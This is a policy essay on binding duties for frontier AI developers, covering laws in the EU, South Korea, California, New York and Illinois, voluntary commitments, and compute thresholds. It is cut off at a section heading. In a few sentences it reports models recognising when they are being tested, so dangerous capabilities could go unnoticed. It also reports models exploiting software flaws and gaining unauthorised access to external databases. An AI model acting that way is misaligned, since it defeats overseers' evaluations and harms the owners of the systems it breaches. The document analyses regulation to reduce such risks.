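# Binding legal duties for developers of the most capable AI systems: disclosure, verification and accountability along the supply chain

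## What targeted binding requirements are and where they came from

Targeted binding requirements are legal duties for the few companies developing the most capable AI models. They may require a company to assess its models for severe risks, publish an account of how it manages those risks, or report serious incidents to an authority. The phrase comes from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to a public consultation. By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea and California had laws of this general kind in force. New York and Illinois had enacted laws that take effect in January 2027, and bills were pending in the US Congress and in California.

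A binding requirement is a legal duty that an authority has some power to enforce. In 2023 governments relied mostly on voluntary promises. The White House brokered commitments from leading AI companies, and before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, the British technology secretary asked seven of them to publish their safety policies. All seven did, but they could have refused without breaking any law, and they could rewrite their policies the following year. A binding duty can still be light. A law that only requires a company to publish a document is as binding as one that requires it to stop training a model.

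"Targeted" requirements apply to a handful of developers, not to most of the people and businesses that use AI. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of a US bill called the FRONTIER Act, said it covers the companies with the most powerful models, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Lawmakers usually identify these developers by the amount of computing used to train their models, often adding a test of revenue or spending.

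The last element is that the duty falls on the developer and concerns the model itself, however people later use it. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks US state legislation, described California's 2025 law as shifting regulatory focus from the users of AI to its developers. A developer under such a law owes the same duties whether its customers use the model to draft emails or to run a power station, and it may owe some of them before it has any customers.

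### Regulation by sector and by type of use

Most regulation of AI works differently. Under sectoral regulation, each existing authority applies its own law to AI in its field. In Britain, for example, a company that makes a medical device containing AI answers to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which can require it to take an unsafe device off the market. The agency deals with the device and its manufacturer, and may never contact whoever trained the underlying model.

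Under rules based on type of use, a legislature lists the uses of AI it considers dangerous and attaches duties to them in every sector. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the EU's main AI law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. A bank and a supermarket that sort job applications with AI therefore come under the same rules, whichever company's model the software uses.

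One statute can combine several of these approaches. The EU AI Act sets rules by type of use and separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, with additional duties for the most advanced ones. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the country's law covers "high-impact" uses, sets safety duties for high-performance AI and requires transparency for AI that generates content. The UK government intended its proposal to add to sector regulation, not replace it.

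### What a frontier model is

The AI models in question are very large mathematical functions. They take in text or images as numbers and use billions or trillions of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, to compute a prediction, also as numbers. These values are random at the start of training. The developer then breaks text into short fragments called tokens and runs them through the model. The model predicts each next token, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold enough of the patterns in the text for the model to write, translate, program and answer questions.

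Developers do not program these abilities in one by one, and the UK government noted that they do not always know which capabilities a model has before they test it. This is part of the reason the laws put so much emphasis on testing and disclosure.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, serves as a rough measure of a model's scale. Engineers commonly estimate it as

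C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to work out the correction. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 10²⁶. That happens to be the figure in New York's law. A frontier model there is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A foundation model, in turn, is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

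The UK government defines a frontier model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced models. This definition sets no numerical threshold, so a model stops qualifying when better ones appear, even though it has not changed. If a statute instead sets a fixed number, every model above it stays covered, however ordinary it becomes.

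After this first and most expensive stage, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, and on trial answers scored by people or automatic checks, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Other companies can then adapt the result. Some fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of specialised data. Many leave the weights as they are and add written instructions, a database or connections to other software. All of this usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training, so a few companies train frontier models and a great many build on them. Developers usually either keep the weights on computers they control and sell use of the model over the internet, or release open weights, which anyone can download, run and change.

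### Who stands in the supply chain

The UK government illustrated the chain with an invented case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool runs on a foundation model from a company outside the UK. It shortlists candidates automatically, and it rejects a Ms Smith, who is plainly suited to the job. With a cloud provider added at the top, the chain runs as follows:

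1. The cloud provider rents out the data centres and chips on which the model is trained and run.
2. The frontier developer trains the model and sells access to it. EU law uses the word "provider" for a company in this position.
3. The downstream developer, Quantum Talent Technologies, builds the recruitment tool on top of the model.
4. The deployer, Count Your Pennies, uses the tool in its own work.
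5. The user is the recruiting manager who reads the shortlist. Ms Smith, whom the result harms, has used nothing.

Real supply chains are more complicated. Chip makers and suppliers of training data are further up the chain, and one company may have several roles, for instance by renting out computing power, training a model and selling a finished chatbot.

The case also shows whom each style of regulation would cover. The British data protection regulator could act against Count Your Pennies if the firm had processed Ms Smith's data unfairly. A rule by type of use, like the EU's rule for CV-sorting, would apply to the recruitment tool and to the firm using it. Only a duty on developers would cover the company that trained the model, which in this case is abroad.

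### The UK response of February 2024

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy plans, that proposed no new AI law. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. A twelve-week consultation followed, and the government published its response on 6 February 2024. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) presented the response as the first time the government had recognised that voluntary commitments might not be enough.

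The government still held that, for the large majority of AI systems, regulators do better to look at how people use AI in a particular setting, because the setting determines the risk. It doubted that this approach would work for what it called highly capable general-purpose AI, because the regulators' powers might not reach the source of the risk.

A general-purpose model goes into products in many sectors, so a single flaw can cause harm across the economy. The government's example was a biased model used in both healthcare and recruitment. No single regulator has a remit that wide. Many regulators also struggle to enforce their rules against the companies that design and train the models, because existing law tends to apply where the models are used. Yet the organisations using them may be badly placed to identify the risks, let alone reduce them. An organisation such as Count Your Pennies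 cannot inspect a foreign developer's training data. The government concluded that developers of these models had the "least clear legal responsibilities", even though their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks.

The government claimed only a partial gap in existing regulation. It acknowledged that the data protection, competition and medical regulators could already act against some developers. It also thought that a highly capable model built for one field, such as biology, was more likely to fall within an existing regulator's remit, and it put off deciding whether such models needed their own rules.

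It also described limits to voluntary measures. Companies were competing intensely to release ever more capable systems, their commercial incentives might not match the public good, and their promises would become much harder to oversee if many more firms reached the frontier. The duties under consideration might cover transparency about training data, risk management, corporate governance, and action against misuse and unfair bias. It offered no draft bill. The law firm Cooley thought the duties were intended to fill the gap in existing regulation, and expected an update by the end of 2024.

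Ms Smith suffers discrimination, and a duty on developers to deal with unfair bias might have helped her. The later American state laws address much rarer harms. New York's, for example, focuses on the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These laws fill part of the gap that the British government described.

### The conditions and the open questions

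The government expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". Acting too early, in its view, could produce rules that missed the real risks, went out of date quickly or stifled innovation. It therefore set conditions, all of which had to hold before it would legislate:

- existing mitigations were no longer adequate;
- it had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
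- it lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- it was confident that binding measures would reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

These conditions are demanding, because a minister has to show both that the alternatives fall short and that the new remedy will work. They came with no deadline and no definition of "adequate". They are also somewhat circular, because the government would have judged whether voluntary cooperation was enough partly on evidence obtained through voluntary cooperation. Much of the evidence about what the models could do was to come from the government's new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced systems but is not a regulator, and its access to those systems depended on pledges from the companies.

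The response ended its discussion of developers with a long list of questions for further work, most of which anyone drafting a law of this kind has to settle. Some concerned scope, such as which risks to address, which systems to cover, and whether computing power or tests of capability made a better trigger. Others concerned the duties themselves, such as whether developers should ever have to pause a model's development, whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release, and whether these companies needed special rules of corporate governance. The government also asked what enforcement should look like, what new powers regulators would need, and whether civil or criminal liability had to change. It asked how to give companies certainty while keeping the rules adaptable, how to avoid shutting out new competitors, and whether other actors in the supply chain, such as cloud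 and data providers, were also hard for regulators to reach.

### The measures as of December 2026

The phrase came from Britain, but other governments were already moving toward binding rules. The response mentioned that the United States was exploring mandatory reporting for the most powerful systems, and the EU's law entered into force six months later.

- The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai.
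- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they meet those duties. It is separate from the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act won approval in December 2024 and took full effect on 22 January 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The ministry in charge is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year, the US International Trade Administration notes.
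- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, the date of the governor's approval in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and its requirements began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.
- New York's RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, received the governor's signature on 19 December 2025. The governor signed amendments that produced the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
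- Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, apart from its duties on safety frameworks and audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates to 1 January 2028.
- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bipartisan federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee in the House of Representatives, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.
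- California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is a bill to strengthen SB 53, introduced on 7 December 2026 according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The session that will consider it starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, as White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reported.

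## Whether to bind developers by law at all

The case for binding frontier developers by law rests on four claims:

- A frontier model could cause, or help someone to cause, very severe harm.
- The developer knows more about that danger than anyone else does, and would bear only part of the cost.
- No existing regulator has authority over the model itself.
- Companies can drop their voluntary promises, and competition gives them a reason to.

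The case for binding developers by law depends on two premises: developers would not bear all the losses from a disaster, and they do not reliably keep their promises. If they bore all the losses, self-interest would lead them to take much of the care a regulator would require. If they reliably kept their promises, a law would mostly add paperwork.

### The possibility of severe harm

Most of the evidence comes from tests of what models can do, but some comes from real misuse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also cites companies' own security analyses, which found that criminals and state-linked groups had used AI tools in cyberattacks. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found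 thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks.

A sceptic can grant all this and still doubt that the models make a disaster much more likely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found that some experts thought the gravest risks were decades away, while others expected society-scale harm within months. The report recommended that policymakers look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. A chatbot adds little danger by reciting a published laboratory procedure, but it adds more if it can work out why a novice's experiment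 failed and how to fix it.

Some critics would rather wait for observed harm before binding developers by law. Bommasani and colleagues answer that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. The comparison overstates how well AI testing can predict harm, because testing has no theory behind it as solid as nuclear physics. Bengio and colleagues also found that models were increasingly able to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

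Severe harm remains possible, but there is no agreement on how likely it is. That possibility justifies requiring a company to disclose what it has found, which costs fairly little, but it is a weaker basis for forbidding a company to train a model, which could cost a great deal.

### What developers know and what they stand to lose

The developer is the first to test a model and, for a time, the only one to use it. Outsiders see what the company chooses to publish. Bommasani and colleagues describe how this went badly in two older industries. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally while the public debated without that knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

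A simplified example shows how a company can underinvest in safety without bad motives. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm that would cost society $1 trillion. The safeguard saves society $1 billion on average, so it is well worth buying. But a company with assets of $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own average saving is only $100 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so on purely financial grounds the company should not buy it.

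Lawsuits and lost customers put some of the cost of harm back on developers, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Plaintiffs have brought wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google, among others, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. But plaintiffs can sue only after the harm has happened, must prove what caused it, and can't recover more than the company has. Customers can punish only the failures they hear about.

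### Whether existing law already reaches the model

The British government argued in 2024 that existing regulators could only partly regulate the model itself. Events in the United States in 2026 suggest that governments can do more without a new statute than that argument implied. In June, within days of Anthropic publicly releasing Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive that cited national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI then limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities.

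Powers such as export controls suit emergencies better than routine risk management. An export-control order does not require a developer to test for anything, publish its results or report an accident. It also depends on officials seeing a threat to national security, and a biased or unreliable model may never pose one. Companies also cannot easily plan for an order that officials may issue at their discretion.

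Existing law may be enough for some harms once someone has identified them. Bommasani and colleagues thought that a system for reporting incidents could alert authorities to risks they already had the power to address. A review of those powers would then show where new ones were needed.

### How well companies kept their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed up to eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on capabilities and safety. They said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

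*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on each. A company met an indicator if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done as it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

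A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements confidential. Some signatories barely develop models of their own. The scores also cannot show whether a company did anything it would not have done anyway. They do establish a failure of accountability. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, and the companies' own publications left nearly half of their promises unconfirmed.

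At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies went further. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a framework was the easiest of these commitments to check and probably the easiest to keep.

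Twelve companies published frameworks after the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and it assessed documents, which may differ from what companies do in practice. The wording of the documents is a bigger problem than the scores. For steps as important as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so no reader could tell afterwards whether they had kept their word. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let all of them lower their standards together. A company that adopted all the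 best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall was a matter of choice.

Companies have since retreated from the promise to stop. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as dangers approached, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. The grades are partly subjective, and the panel included the founder of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53. The changes to the pledges are easier to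 verify because the companies had put the pledges in writing.

The companies reply, reasonably, that a developer that stops alone may only hand its lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all supported the option of a pause, provided well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms everyone can verify. The risk of losing ground to rivals explains why unilateral promises fail. It is also an argument for legislation, because a statute can bind competitors at once, even if rivals abroad remain free to carry on.

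The latest American arrangement is again voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House, a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Deadlines published by the White House in December give each company until the end of 2026 to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

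In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Wang and colleagues noted that companies can use voluntary measures to try out different methods and to work to one standard in countries with different legal systems. The new deadlines are more precise than anything in the 2023 commitments, but a company that misses one will not have broken the law.

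### Who bears the cost and who writes the rules

Compliance has a fixed cost. A company needs much the same lawyers, documents and tests whether it earns $200 million a year or $200 billion, so the smallest company covered bears the heaviest burden relative to its size. If the rules are demanding enough, they could protect today's leaders from challengers.

In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July of that year, proposed exempting smaller companies by adding a revenue test to the computing threshold, to avoid overburdening startups. According to the bill's sponsor in the legislature, the companies it covered were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their models. Writing and publishing a safety protocol costs little by comparison. A developer with less revenue may also build something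 dangerous, so the draft directed the attorney general to report to the legislature if such developers began to create substantial catastrophic risk. Several business groups still opposed the bill, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress.

Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. If they help to design a test, they may prefer one that they already pass and that a newcomer would find expensive. In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that oversees American brokers. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act.

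Experts also move between advising governments and working for AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) discloses that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the California report, has since joined Anthropic, and that an adviser to that report's sequel has joined OpenAI. Neither move shows that the advice was biased, but a government that relies on a small pool of specialists will keep facing this problem.

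The risk that AI companies could shape the law in their own favor is a stronger objection to particular laws than to legislation in general. Under a purely voluntary system, the same companies write the rules and judge their own compliance, whereas a legislature at least holds hearings where their competitors and critics can object.

### SB 1047 and the evidence dilemma

Legislators who act too early may also lock in the wrong practice. Around the time of California's first attempt, developers were starting to get large improvements from inference scaling, or giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. A rule based only on the computing power used in training would have missed this change. A statute that prescribed a particular safety test could have a similar problem, because models can now often recognise when they are being tested.

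That first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down. Before releasing a model, they would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers.

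Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols with enforceable consequences. But he objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also objected that it selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. He then convened the working group that wrote the California report.

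The group built its advice around what the first *International AI Safety Report* had called the evidence dilemma. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if it waits for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. More research does not remove the dilemma when the technology moves faster than the research, and the companies hold much of the best evidence.

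### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues proposed that the law should first produce the missing evidence. Under their "trust but verify" approach, developers remain free to choose how they manage risk, because they have most of the technical expertise. In return, they publish what they do and what they find. Legal protection for independent evaluators and whistleblowers makes it safer for them to contradict a company's account, and incident reports show what happens after release. Legislators can then use this evidence to decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

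This approach is attractive because it would do little harm if the risks turn out to be small, since companies would only have written some documents they did not need. If the risks are large, the government will have had a head start in addressing them. The paper also gives examples of rules that supported both innovation and public trust, including seat belt requirements, building codes and pesticide regulation.

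A disclosure law has two weak points. First, the evidence it produces is only as reliable as the checking, because each company decides what to measure and how to describe it. Second, the law helps only if the government has time to act on what it learns. It does not prevent a sudden leap in capabilities, which is one of the possibilities that make the dilemma serious.

SB 53, also by Wiener, aimed to put this advice into law, and the Senate passed its version 37–0. The veto had changed a lot by the July 2025 draft. SB 1047 would have made developers keep the ability to shut a model down, whereas the committee's amendments to SB 53 only made them disclose whether they had it. SB 1047 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas the SB 53 draft required developers to publish their reasons if they released a model despite a catastrophic risk. The draft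 dropped the proposed new agency and gave enforcement to the attorney general. Despite one of Newsom's objections, it still used computing power to decide which developers it covered.

### Whether disclosure is enough

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point. It argues that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, and that a transparency law still holds developers to safety commitments. When methods change, a company can revise its framework without waiting for the legislature to amend the law. In the meantime, the framework has legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note.

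There is some sign that legal duties work. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies, including xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The companies had been free to do so for years, which suggests that the laws played a part, although the timing does not prove it.

The opposing argument is that disclosure alone is no longer enough. A company that faces a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise as little as possible, and a commitment that says only that the company "may consider" a measure is almost impossible to violate. Stelling and colleagues concluded that without more specific binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a company's practices are adequate. Even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lacked measurable thresholds,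 independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

The evidence has also changed since 2025, when the working group reported that evidence for AI-enabled hacking and loss of control was growing but unclear. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that models had since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They still considered SB 53 a critical first step but said it should not be the last. Their recommendations for California included a stronger system for evaluating models.

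The American Enterprise Institute's argument is about where to begin, so a legislator can accept it and still go further. A disclosure law is most useful when nobody yet knows which safeguard works. It is harder to defend as the only response to a danger when companies have already documented that danger and some already use a safeguard that others could adopt.

### Tests before acting

These arguments apply with different force to different duties, so a legislator can learn more by testing each proposed duty than by asking whether to regulate AI:

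1. What harm would the duty reduce, and how much does the model add to what people could already do without it?
2. Do developers already do this voluntarily, and can an outsider confirm it? If some do and others do not, the duty is feasible and promises have not been enough.
3. Could an existing authority already require the same thing before a model's release, without having to treat it as a national security emergency?
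4. Would the duty still make sense if developers changed the way they build or test models?
5. What would it cost the smallest company covered?
6. Who will read what companies disclose, and what finding would lead the legislature to tighten the law or repeal it?

A duty to protect model weights from theft does well on most of these. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls, and few companies had shown publicly that they guarded against this. The duty also makes sense however developers train their models. Publishing details of their security could help thieves, so companies would have to report them in confidence to an authority with the expertise to assess them. A duty to run one named test before every release does worse, because models may recognise the test and developers may need a different one within a year.

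## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A law aimed at frontier developers needs a rule for identifying them. Most legislatures set a threshold on something measurable and put heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. The Federal Reserve similarly scrutinizes American banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets. Thresholds are always somewhat crude, because risk rises gradually and a company just above a threshold may be no more dangerous than one just below it.

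Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a test for who is covered by starting from the law's purpose. A test of company size makes sense if the aim is to spare startups, while a test of a model's hacking ability is a better fit for preventing cyberattacks. They then consider when a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Without outside checking, companies may decide for themselves that a law does not apply to them. An earlier New York law on AI left that decision to the companies, and many published nothing, so outsiders could not tell whether they were exempt or in breach.

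### Thresholds in current laws and bills

The compute figures below are in operations, often abbreviated FLOP.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Test of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ (presumed systemic risk) | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | None for the safety duties |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Large developer: revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
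| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Large developer: same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Large developer: revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | More than 10²⁶ | Large developer: revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months. Very large developer: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
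| California AB 1 (bill) | 10²⁵ | Large developer: more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |

The California and New York figures come from the legal texts, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois revenue test comes from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan describes AB 1's spending test, and *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) blog post on the bill, gives its compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act text posted by its sponsors misprints the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, but the sponsors clearly meant 10²⁶.

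In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission if training its model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. South Korea's statute leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which also sets criteria for how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people.

The American measures have tiers. In California, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers must publish a safety framework and face the act's fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. The EU, however, can treat a company that heavily modifies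 a model as its provider.

### Training compute

Training compute is the most common test because developers can estimate it before training starts, as they already do to plan their budgets. SB 53 can therefore apply to anyone who has begun to train a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, so some duties can begin before the model is finished. Methods for measuring compute are fairly well established, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm the figure.

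The rule of thumb from earlier, compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens, shows how the thresholds work. Take a model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters (200 billion) and 3 × 10¹³ training tokens (30 trillion):

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of California's, so the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but would fall outside California's SB 53.

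Now suppose the developer continues with reinforcement learning, the later training on scored trial answers. If this takes twice as much compute as the original training, it adds 7.2 × 10²⁵, and the total becomes

3.6 × 10²⁵ + 7.2 × 10²⁵ = 1.08 × 10²⁶

The model is now just over California's threshold, but only if later training counts. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all count subsequent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also uses a cumulative total. If later training didn't count, a developer could do most of its training at that stage and stay exempt.

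Even with the clause, whether a model is covered can depend on how the developer counts operations. During reinforcement learning, the model writes trial answers and then learns from them. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If the developer trains on everything the model writes, writing accounts for a quarter of the 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that left out the writing step would report 9 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold. The American texts include "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both steps, but they give no method of calculation, so a regulator would do well to publish one.

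A high threshold also leaves out some well-known developers. Using outside estimates of training compute, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both Mistral, of France, and Cohere, of Canada, below 10²⁶ as of 30 July 2026. This is a flaw if their models pose the dangers the law is meant to address, which training compute can't establish.

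### What training compute misses

Compute measures what went into a model, and the connection between that and what the model can do is getting looser.

One reason is inference scaling, the extra computing used while a model works on an answer. The model in the example uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. A thousand-token answer takes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations and a million tokens of reasoning take 4 × 10¹⁷, but neither adds to the training total.

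Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. A developer that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model in 2026 could train an equally capable one with 6 × 10²⁵ in 2027. A law with a compute threshold between those two figures would cover the earlier model but not the later one, even though the later one could do just as much harm.

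In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities without having to develop them from scratch. Training a student with 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters on 5 × 10¹² tokens from the teacher takes about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than one percent of California's threshold. If the teacher is the 200-billion-parameter model from the example, producing those tokens takes another 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total, about 2.9 × 10²⁴, is still well below even the EU threshold.

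The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally tried to close this gap by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments repealed that text, and the replacement has no equivalent. SB 53 does not explicitly cover distilled models either, as a comparison of the two laws on JD Supra pointed out. One difficulty with the repealed clause was that a rival can distil a model through ordinary paid access without the original model's developer knowing. But the clause would have covered a developer that distilled its own frontier model.

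Unreleased models make this harder to detect. A company could train a very large model, keep it for its own researchers, and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. Under SB 53 the company would still be a frontier developer, because coverage depends on training, not release. But the smaller model would probably not count as a frontier model, so the company might not have to publish a transparency report for the only model its customers use. Outsiders would also struggle to check the compute used for a model they did not know existed. Some laws impose separate duties for internal use.

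Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter for identifying developers that may need a closer look, and that it should not be the only test. Compute also does not reflect how a model is distributed.

### Revenue and research spending

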